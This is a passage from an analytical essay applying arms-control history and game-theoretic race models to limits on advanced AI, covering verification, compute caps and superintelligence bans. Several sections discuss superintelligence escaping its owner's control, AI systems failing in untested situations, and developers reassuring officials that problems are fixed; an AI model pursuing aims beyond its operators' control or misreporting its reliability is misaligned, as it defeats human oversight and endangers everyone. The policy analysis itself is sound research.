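| Gas, mines and cluster munitions high | Low | 16 | 1 | 0 |

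If all the disputed weapons are rated low in military value, 87 per cent of the limits on low-value weapons succeeded, compared with only 17 per cent of those on high-value weapons. Rating gas high changes these figures to 90 and 27 per cent. The change is small because the high-value group gains the failed declaration of 1899 as well as the successes of 1925 and 1993. Even if mines and cluster munitions are also rated high, only a third of the high-value limits succeeded. The weak version of the claim therefore fits the record well however one rates the disputed weapons.

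These figures probably overstate the gap, because hindsight may have raised the ratings of weapons whose limits failed. Some entries also overlap, such as the two on submarines. The count also favours newer treaties. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years and the INF Treaty 31, both longer than the Mine Ban Treaty has been in force, but they count as temporary because they have ended.

Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, concludes that efforts to ban a technology usually fail once it is central to military power. The count supports her conclusion about bans. Of the two high-value successes in the first row, the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five possessors keep their weapons, and the restraint on anti-satellite weapons was never a ban. Unless gas was highly useful, no lasting ban on the list took away a weapon its possessors could not replace. The strong version is therefore defensible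 only as a claim about bans, because rivals have accepted caps on the weapons they valued most and kept to them for decades.

Low military value does not guarantee a ban either. Devereaux mentions the Davy Crockett, a small American nuclear weapon of the 1960s that soldiers fired from a tripod or a jeep. Its range was only a few kilometres, which left the crew uncomfortably close to the explosion. The army withdrew it after about a decade, and no treaty specifically addressed it. Many bad weapons probably disappear this way, because nobody needs a treaty to get rid of weapons that armies are already discarding. Lists of arms control agreements seldom include them, which makes low value look more closely tied to successful bans than it is.

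### What the limits on useful weapons had in common

Most of the longer-lasting limits on useful weapons involved very few states. The missile treaties had two parties at first, and the naval treaty had five. With so few parties, each government could see what it was getting in return for its own restraint. The small membership also made the treaties fragile, because North Korea, Iran and China could all undermine them from outside. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an exception, with 193 parties, but most of them never had chemical weapons.

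Governments could also check on each other. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention both ban possession, and the same two countries had the largest programmes for both kinds of weapon. The Soviet Union violated the biological convention, which had no inspections, while Russia and the United States destroyed their declared chemical weapons under inspection. The comparison is rough, since relations between the two countries were much better in 1993 than in 1972. But it fits the idea that the temptation to cheat does more to prevent agreements on useful weapons than the loss of the weapons themselves.

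A state that cheated by building more missiles or battleships could expect the other side to do the same. Neither side had disarmed so far that it would have been helpless in the meantime. A state can withstand cheating for a while more easily under a cap than under a ban, because it still has most of its weapons.

Equal limits seem to help, though states have sometimes agreed to unequal ones. The ABM and INF treaties set the same limits for both sides, although the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Japan accepted a lower limit than Britain and the United States in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, and later withdrew largely because of it.

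The INF Treaty had all of these advantages, but it ended after Russia violated it and China built the kinds of missiles that the United States and Russia had given up.

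## What states expect from advanced AI, and which limits would cost them most

Much of what governments hope to get from AI has nothing to do with war, whereas battleships, missiles and nerve gas are worth almost nothing to a country at peace. The fourth step of the argument from utility, that advanced AI promises very large gains, is probably true of AI as a whole. But hardly anyone proposes that states give up AI entirely, and the proposed limits differ widely in how much of those gains they would take away.

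### What governments say they expect

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a Trump administration policy document, predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution. Its title refers to the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. A government that expects this to happen again will worry about its position relative to other countries as well as its own income. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the same possibility, but calls AI's future impact uncertain.

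The Department of Energy (2025) says that AI will double the productivity of American research and engineering within a decade. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". The department wants AI agents to help run battles, from planning campaigns to striking targets, and it wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release.

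The Chinese State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030, when AI should be a major source of economic growth. It also calls for AI to speed up major scientific discoveries. In the five-year plan of March 2026, translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, China promises to explore "pathways towards general AI", speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces", and make it easier for the armed forces to adopt civilian technology. Tang points out in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that Chinese leaders have promised the last of these for years, which suggests that earlier efforts achieved little.

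Britain is a middle power with strong AI research, but it relies mostly on American companies for frontier models. When the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that full adoption could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year. The government said this could be worth an average of up to £47 billion a year over a decade. In its June 2025 defence review, it promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027.

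Officials write strategies partly to win budgets and attract investors, so these documents are poor forecasts. They are better evidence of what governments believe, or at least want others to think they believe. States decide whether to accept a limit based on what they actually believe.

### How large the economic gains might be

According to AI News, the Council of Economic Advisers found that AI investment raised American GDP by 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025. But this figure mainly measures the building of data centres and is weak evidence of whether AI makes anyone more productive.

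Estimates of the future economic gains from AI vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a well-known sceptic, calculated in 2024 that AI would affect about 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut their cost by around 15 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over the decade. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could raise world output by 7 per cent over ten years, assuming that firms adopt it widely and displaced workers find other productive work. Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that growth could exceed 30 per cent a year if AI replaced people in nearly all work, including research. The main objection is that slow experiments, scarce energy and regulation would keep growth well below that rate.

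These estimates differ so much partly because they describe different technologies. Acemoglu asked what tools like those of the early 2020s could profitably do, and took one of his main figures from a study of image recognition. Models have since improved a great deal, so his estimate is probably too low. Davidson wrote about machines that could replace almost any worker.

### Why AI is unlike a mine or a shell

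A government that gives up mines can close a factory and give its soldiers an alternative. Companies own most AI, and the Department of War plans to rely on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into it. A strict limit on AI would therefore hurt investors, employees and customers who have nothing to do with weapons, and many of them would lobby against it.

Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise to use "no AI" in war to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Nobody could have said whether such a promise allowed an army to move troops on civilian railways or buy weapons from ordinary factories. Much military AI is similarly mundane, such as software that predicts when a vehicle will need repair. But governments did negotiate limits on specific products of industry, including submarines, aircraft and gas. Some of those limits failed,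 but not because submarines were impossible to define or because the limits would have ended civilian flying. So a technology's many uses don't prevent states from limiting one of them.

AI's future military value is also unknown. This can make a limit easier to accept, since no army depends on weapons that don't yet exist. But a government may refuse to give up something that could decide wars. Scharre and Lamberth think this reluctance is a real obstacle, because armed forces already see AI as "game-changing" and may overrate it.

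### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so civilian use alone cannot explain why states manage to limit some technologies and not others. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two features matter. One is how easily inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely they need to look. The other is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might learn.

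They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some technologies changed over time, so there are 29 cases.

| Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | Spread | Cases | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | Narrow | 2 | Agreements, as on long-range missiles in the 1970s |
| With difficulty | Narrow | 6 | Some agreements, often narrow or with close inspection, as for nuclear materials |
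| Easily | Wide | 16 | Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none, as for warships |
| With difficulty | Wide | 5 | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone", because states need close inspections but cannot accept them. The group contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only agreement they found in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

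Their best evidence comes from technologies that moved between groups. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so American negotiators wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. American intelligence could tell them apart from a distance, and the two sides agreed to limits without inspections. In space, however, civilian and military technology became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that any ban on anti-satellite weapons cover the American space shuttle. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

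This comparison is useful because the two rivals stayed the same while the technology changed. But their relationship also changed, and the dead zone contains only five cases. The superpowers largely held back from anti-satellite weapons even without a treaty, so failed talks do not always lead to unrestrained competition.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges" because outsiders will struggle to identify military AI and because AI will be part of nearly everything. This prediction is reasonable for AI as a whole, but chips, models and applications differ in these respects.

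The study leaves out components such as microprocessors, partly because states had little to gain from limiting them together. States may have more to gain from jointly limiting the chips that train frontier AI. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a data centre was doing military or civilian work, but a limit on total computing power would cover both. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited missiles whatever warhead they carried, because the warheads were harder to check. The supply chain for advanced chips also has a few bottlenecks. In 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment. Scharre and Lamberth warn that such controls encourage countries to build their own chip industries, and that more efficient training may reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

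Trained models fit the dead zone very well. A model is a file, and the same file can help a bank write software or an army plan a campaign. The Department of War wants the latest commercial models, so there may be no separate military model for an inspector to find. Inspecting a model could expose commercial and military secrets, and its owner could change the software as soon as the inspectors left.

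Applications vary more. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit a system's observable behavior rather than the system itself. For example, governments could agree on how unmanned warships should behave near other vessels. The drawback is that nobody discovers a violation until it has happened, and by then it may have done serious damage.

Limits that ignore a technology's purpose are easier to check, but they also prohibit its harmless or lawful uses. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of swarms of small drones that hunt people. Nobody can see from outside whether a drone chooses its own targets, so they suggest that states could ban all small armed drones, which would be much simpler to verify. Since the war in Ukraine, however, few armies would consider such a ban. Negotiators over AI will often have to choose between making a limit easier to check and letting states keep more of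 the uses they value.

### Five limits compared

The ratings below are rough judgements of the cost of renunciation, economic losses included. They don't cover how easily states could check compliance.

| Limit | What a state gives up | Main substitutes | Who loses most | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Retaliation without a human order | Hidden submarines; commanders with authority to launch | States with small, vulnerable arsenals | Low |
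| No AI help with biological weapons | Some freedom in research and in publishing models | Vetted access for laboratories | Biologists; developers of open models | Low to moderate |
| No fully autonomous attacks on people | Weapons that find and attack people without an operator | Remote control; autonomous attacks on vehicles | States short of soldiers | Moderate, probably rising |
| A cap on training or capability growth | Future growth, discoveries and military power | Existing models, used more widely | The leading country and its companies | High, but disputed |
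| No superintelligence until it can be controlled | A possible overwhelming advantage | All weaker AI | Whoever expects to build it first | From less than nothing to enormous |

A state would want a machine to launch its nuclear weapons mainly if it feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union had that fear and built a system called Perimeter, which reportedly still left the last step to officers in a bunker. If states agreed to keep the launch decision with humans, AI could still help detect an attack, so armed forces would lose very little. Scharre and Lamberth note that a rival probably could not observe whether a state was complying. That matters less here than for other limits, because a false alarm could destroy a state that trusted the machine, so each state has a good reason to keep a human in charge even if its rival cheats. In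 the model's terms, *b* (what a state loses by renouncing the weapon) is probably smaller than *h* (the gain from joining whatever others do). This may be why Joe Biden and Xi Jinping were able in 2024 to affirm human control over nuclear use.

Most states have already renounced biological weapons, so a rule against AI help with making them would not take away any weapon these states openly want. It would hinder research, because knowledge that helps scientists design a vaccine can also help someone make a germ more dangerous, and a strict filter will block some of both uses. Governments could reduce this harm by giving approved laboratories fuller access. Open models are harder to control, because a developer can filter requests to a model it runs itself but not to copies that others have downloaded. China's State Council promotes open-source AI, so a strict rule might hurt China more than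 a country whose leading companies keep their models closed.

States would lose more from a ban on fully autonomous attacks on people. In Ukraine both armies jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and a drone that can choose its own target keeps working when the link fails. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits their range. Requiring an operator to approve every target also limits how many drones that operator can handle at once. A state with few soldiers and a long border would value an unattended drone for the same reason that Finland valued its tripwires. Negotiators could reduce the loss by allowing autonomous attacks on vehicles and missiles, or by letting a drone finish an attack on a person whom an operator has already chosen. Either exception would let armies keep much of what they want but would make violations harder to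 recognise.

### The cost of slowing down

A cap on training differs from these limits because it would apply to hospitals and banks as well as armies. If AI would eventually raise American output by 7 per cent, delaying the whole process by a year would cost 7 per cent of one year's output, or about $2 trillion. If the eventual gain were only 1 per cent, the same delay would cost about $300 billion.

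A one-year cap would cost less than this in both cases, because businesses could keep adopting the models they already have. The small gains Acemoglu predicts come almost entirely from such adoption. People who accept his estimate should therefore think a cap is fairly cheap, whereas people who expect growth of 30 per cent a year should expect it to cost far more than any weapons ban in history. Governments that promise voters a new industrial revolution are presumably closer to the second view, or will at least find it awkward to argue for the first.

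What each country would lose militarily depends on how negotiators design the cap. If every country had to stop where it was, the leader would keep its lead, and China would object as Japan did to its smaller share of battleships. If the cap set one ceiling for everyone, the followers could catch up, and the United States would lose most. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that China's plan puts wide use of AI ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier, which suggests that a ceiling might suit China fairly well. But the plan also calls for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, so China evidently expects to need frontier AI too. Britain would lose access to better foreign models but has fewer companies whose value depends on building them.

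States might lose less from a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, than from a cap on training, though a ban sounds more drastic. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. Under such a ban, every existing product could stay on sale, and developers could keep improving AI for particular jobs such as designing drugs. But nobody knows exactly how much training would produce superintelligence. If governments could enforce the ban only by capping training well below that amount, states would lose as much as they would from the cap.

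### A system its owner cannot control

The case for banning superintelligence rests largely on the claim that it would be useless to whoever built it. Military utility depends on a weapon doing what its owner wants. A system that pursues other aims adds nothing to its owner's power, and it may endanger the owner more than anyone else because it starts inside the owner's networks. A government that believed this would give up nothing by waiting, so low military utility would favour the ban.

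A state's estimate of the risk of losing control can decide whether it wants to build superintelligence, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state that keeps control of it and brings a loss of 1,000 if control fails. A government that puts the chance of failure at 5 per cent expects to gain 45 (95 − 50) and wants to go ahead. A government that puts it at 15 per cent expects to lose 65 (85 − 150) and should refuse to build the system even if no treaty forbids it. The two governments disagree only about the risk, and the break-even point is about 9 per cent. A government may reason differently if it expects a rival to build the system anyway, since its own restraint might then protect nobody.

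Current policy gives little reason to expect governments to start with a high estimate of the risk from misaligned AI. In its memo, the Department of War tells the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its operators intend. The memo is about the military use of today's models, not superintelligence, but it shows that American defence officials take the risk of moving too slowly more seriously. China's State Council says that AI should be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but in a document mainly intended to speed up AI adoption across the country.

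Governments may also be slow to raise their estimates of the risk that an AI system will fail. A system can follow orders in thousands of routine tasks and still fail in a situation that nobody tested, so a good record may reassure officials more than it should. Armies have tended to respond to unreliable weapons by trying to fix them. After gas blew back at Loos, for example, they changed how they delivered it and kept using it. Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for a disaster, but he had nuclear weapons to fall back on. A leader who expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power may see no substitute for it.

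Scharre and Lamberth expect armed forces to judge AI more accurately as they gain experience with it, but by then they may depend on it too much to give it up. With superintelligence, a government might change its mind only after losing control of the system. Failures in weaker systems could provide an earlier warning, but only if officials accepted that stronger systems would fail in the same way. Developers would have a strong incentive to tell them that the problem had been fixed.

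## When a state would accept a costly limit on AI

A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway has to compare a future in which everybody races with one in which everybody accepts a limit, rather than only judge whether the technology is too dangerous. Both futures carry some risk. Even if the state expects large gains, a limit could still be the better choice, because the state would keep some of those gains and might face much less danger.

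### Racing or agreeing

Suppose racing gives a state a chance *w* of winning a prize worth *V*, and a chance *q* of a loss *L* that everyone shares. An agreement gives it a share *s* of the prize and a lower chance *r* of the loss. Racing is then worth *wV* − *qL*, and agreeing is worth *sV* − *rL*. The state prefers the agreement if

(*q* − *r*)*L* > (*w* − *s*)*V*

The left side is the danger that the agreement removes, and the right side is the gain that the state gives up. If *V* is 100, *L* is 1,000 and *s* is 0.4, two states with equal shares would get 80 between them instead of 100, because slowing down delays some of the benefits. A state that thinks it has an even chance of winning (*w* = 0.5) expects to lose 10 by agreeing, so the agreement has to cut the risk by more than 1 percentage point. A state that thinks it has a 0.9 chance expects to lose 50, so the risk has to fall by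 more than 5 points.

The condition depends only on how much an agreement would reduce the risk, not on the total risk. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent could still refuse an agreement it thought would only lower that to 29.5 per cent, while one that put the chance at 2 per cent could accept an agreement it expected to remove nearly all of the risk.

A limit is hard to agree on when both rivals expect to win. If each puts its chance at 0.9, at least one of them is wrong, but each acts on its own estimate. An agreement that cut the risk by 3 points would appeal to both if they thought the race was even, but to neither if both were confident. Offering them more of the prize would not help, since each would want a share above 0.6. Agreement is easier when one state really does have a 0.9 chance of winning and both know it. The leader could then take 0.65 of the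 prize and the follower 0.15, and both would be better off than in a race.

Winning may also be worth less than governments think. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) would completely dominate the losers. If *V* were 50, the required cuts in risk would halve, to 0.5 and 2.5 points.

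Even a state that prefers an agreement to a race may not keep it. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent if both sides race and 2 per cent if both hold back, with *w* at 0.5. Racing is worth −50 and the agreement is worth 20. But a state that secretly kept racing while its rival held back might have a 0.95 chance of the prize. If racing alone carried a 6 per cent risk, cheating would be worth 35, and the state would be tempted. At 8 per cent, cheating would be worth only 15, and the state would do better to comply.

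Whether a state would keep to a limit on AI depends a lot on where its government thinks the danger comes from. If the danger comes mainly from haste, the state may think cheating is fairly safe, because it can take its time when no one else is racing. If the danger comes from the technology itself, racing alone is almost as dangerous as racing together, so the state has some reason to comply even without outside enforcement.

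### What the race models add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

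If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams settles on a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Below that level, the extra risk from cutting safety further outweighs the better chance of winning. Setting *μ* to 1 in the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
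|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and in these examples more teams make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety precautions to stay ahead.

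However, the teams choose only once and cannot respond to each other or make a deal. A disaster is also never worse than losing to a bitter rival, because *e* cannot exceed 1. This rules out the kind of loss that would make a state want an agreement.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that restriction. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and losing control of it can do more harm than winning does good. If that harm is small enough, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If it is very large, both pause without needing to trust each other. In between, each may pause only if it expects the other to, or the leader may pause while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage, and when there is some uncertainty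 about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

The paper assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. That 15-point reduction is three times what even the confident state in the example above would demand, so the assumptions favour a moratorium. Two of the paper's seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. Even so, Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

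*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, that players will race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Everyone suffers the disaster no matter who causes it, so the loss doesn't affect a player's choice between going first and coming second. In the notation above, this is the case where one state's restraint leaves the danger unchanged (*q* = *r*). This is a good argument against expecting either state to stop alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that stops both, because that would reduce the risk.

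Whether rivals can rely on each other to stop depends on what they can see. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology that could destroy them both, where stopping is permanent. Once the danger is high enough compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point. If they find out slowly, in some outcomes neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, and when trust is low enough, even two sensible firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can backfire because it tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

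A later model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms speed up, slow down and restart while safety research advances at a steady pace. Firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, and at intermediate levels either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

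This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, but that finding applies to a race nobody can stop, where knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to take risks. Rivals who can stop need to see each other doing so. None of these models rests on data about real AI races, so they are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting what governments will do.

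### Known and unknown thresholds

Research on climate change provides some experimental evidence on how people behave when they can avoid a shared catastrophe only by acting together. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost a large sum. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

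Ten groups played each of four versions of the game. In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the other three, the loss was random (between €10 and €20), the threshold was random (between 100 and 200 chips), or both were.

| Version | Average chips per group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both known | 150.9 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| Loss uncertain | 155.5 | All 10 avoided it |
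| Threshold uncertain | 77.2 | None avoided it |
| Both uncertain | 79.9 | None avoided it |

The incentives explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, an equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine students bought exactly their shares, a student who bought nothing would save €6 but lose €15. With an uncertain threshold, each chip beyond the hundredth cost €1 and lowered the chance of the loss by 1 percentage point. Including the 5 cents that every chip paid, it was worth 20 cents to the buyer and €2 to the whole group. Each student therefore did better by leaving the expensive chips to the others, even though everyone would have gained if all had bought them.

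When students knew the threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least what they had pledged. In the two versions with an uncertain threshold, 82 and 75 per cent contributed less than they had pledged.

Most groups failed to reach a threshold even when there was only slight uncertainty about where it lay. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, report that in a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg no group succeeded when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, and 40 per cent did when it lay between 145 and 155. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's own experiment, 240 people played ten rounds in groups of six, and some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. At the average threshold, 30 per cent of groups without a warning would have succeeded, compared with 70 per cent of groups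 given a precise warning. With only ten groups of each kind, that difference could be due to chance, but the precise warning clearly raised contributions.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, which is encouraging for AI because governments might not need to agree on how bad a loss of control would be. But nobody knows how capable a system has to be before its developers lose control of it, and this kind of uncertainty did ruin cooperation. Negotiators could choose a clear line themselves, such as a cap on training. A state that crossed it slightly would not expect disaster to follow, though, so the line would not keep states cooperating the way the known threshold kept the students cooperating.

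Unlike the students, states can also watch each other, respond over many years and punish defectors. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that fear of catastrophe is enough, and recommend penalties such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. An AI agreement could similarly penalize defectors by restricting their access to advanced chips.

### How much inspection is enough

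The possibility of cheating can be added to the model in which *b* is what a state loses by renouncing a technology, *g* what it gains if rivals renounce too, and *h* what it gains from joining regardless. Let *c* be the chance that cheating goes undetected. A state that cheats gets *g* if nobody notices, and nothing if somebody does, because the agreement collapses. Cheating is therefore worth *cg* and honesty *h* + *g* − *b*, so the state keeps the agreement if

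*h* + (1 − *c*)*g* > *b*

With *b* = 10, *g* = 12 and *h* = 3, *c* must be below about 42 per cent. The same condition applies to a state that intends to be honest but fears a chance *c* that its rivals will cheat and get away with it, because the honest state would then lose *g*.

Inspectors can evidently miss a good deal of cheating before such an agreement becomes worthless, but they can miss less as the stakes rise. If *b* and *g* both double, the limit on *c* drops to about 29 per cent, and if they grow tenfold, it drops to about 19 per cent. In this model, an agreement on a very useful technology is possible, but it needs much better verification than one on a marginal weapon.

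*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states do not simply let inspectors in, even though this would make cheating easy to catch and save both sides the cost of an arms race, because inspectors learn other things as well. Inspection has to reveal enough to reassure the monitoring state, but not so much that this state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If inspection exposed only cheating, some level of it would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, but when it exposes a lot more, there may be no level that satisfies both sides.

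In the example above, suppose inspections cut *c* to 30 per cent. The left side of the condition is then 11.4. If the inspections also reveal secrets worth 1 to the state, its total loss is 11 and it keeps the agreement. If the secrets are worth 2, its total loss is 12 and the state does better without an agreement.

By 1996, for example, Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but it was still obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so to protect Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

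Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. France would then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it against Germany. The powers did manage to limit battleships, whose construction spies and newspapers could follow.

The negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles found a way to verify compliance while limiting what inspectors could learn. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides settled for narrower access, and American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

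These cases fit the theory well, though Coe and Vaynman chose them and each has other possible explanations. Germany and Japan, for example, had ambitions in the 1930s that no inspection scheme would have satisfied.

The problem looks severe for frontier AI because a data centre may hold a company's trained models, its customers' data and military work on the same machines. An inspector with enough access to tell what the chips are doing might also learn how to steal a model or sabotage the building. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate or better remote sensing can ease this problem, and that open societies are easier to check. A neutral body helps only if states believe that nobody has infiltrated it, which Iraq had good reason to doubt. A device that reported only whether a group of chips had exceeded a limit would be the closest equivalent to the missile sensor.

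### Treaties built on chips and data centres

Recent proposals focus on chips because they are easier to find than software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would limit the computing power states may use to train a model. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Members would locate existing chips, gather them in known places and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access, partly to tell whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Members could use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against states that refused to join, and could disrupt a project to build superintelligence if necessary.

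*The Closing Window* (2026) treats a similar scheme as an option for governments to preserve in case they later decide that frontier AI has become too dangerous. Monitoring devices in the hardware would check that the chips weren't used for forbidden training runs and guard against tampering. Governments could prepare much of this without first agreeing on how large the danger is, which makes it more realistic than an immediate ban.

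AI progress comes from better data and algorithms as well as from chips. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two thirds each year, a cap set at a tenth of the dangerous level would lose its whole margin in about two years. If they cut it by five sixths, the margin would last about 15 months. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection.

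The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might check this. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors would have few places and people to watch. The paper also predicts that AI will automate much of the research. Inspectors could then no longer rely on watching a few experts, although automated researchers would still need chips to run on. A ban on research would also be harder to define than a cap on training, because much of the work that makes a model more capable also makes it cheaper or more reliable.

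Gathering chips in a few known places makes cheating easier to spot, but it also shows a rival what to attack. A state that opens most of its computing power to inspection may fear losing it all on the first day of a war. The provision for disrupting a project is also risky, because a nuclear-armed state might treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war. If other members expected that, they might not use the provision.

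### The case for expecting refusal

The sceptics' best argument starts from disagreement about the danger. Governments will judge an agreement by what they already believe, and if a government thinks the risk is negligible, the left side of its condition is close to zero. A stronger belief in AI's power may not help. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes that passage to dispute his view of the race. Aschenbrenner reasoned that governments convinced enough of AI's power to fear it would also see that their military and economic position was at stake. In the example, if *V* rises from 100 to 1,000 while *L* stays the same, an agreement has to cut the risk by 10 points instead of 1. For a state confident of winning, the required cut rises from 5 points to 50.

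Roussel and colleagues reply that people increasingly see the danger, and cite opinion polls and open letters from researchers. These are evidence of public concern, but only weak evidence of what governments would give up. Pollsters can ask people whether they want superintelligence delayed without asking what they would give up for a delay, or whether they would still want one if China refused.

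Fast algorithmic progress strengthens the sceptics' case, because a government may doubt that the limit would hold even if everyone signed in good faith. That government would then estimate *r* to be close to *q* and see little reason to give anything up. The 1922 naval treaty stayed useful while aircraft carriers slowly overtook battleships, but a new AI training method could spread in weeks.

Commercial pressure adds to this. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A company also has less to lose than a state, because it can lose no more than its own value and the population bears the rest. A firm may therefore rationally accept a risk that its government should refuse.

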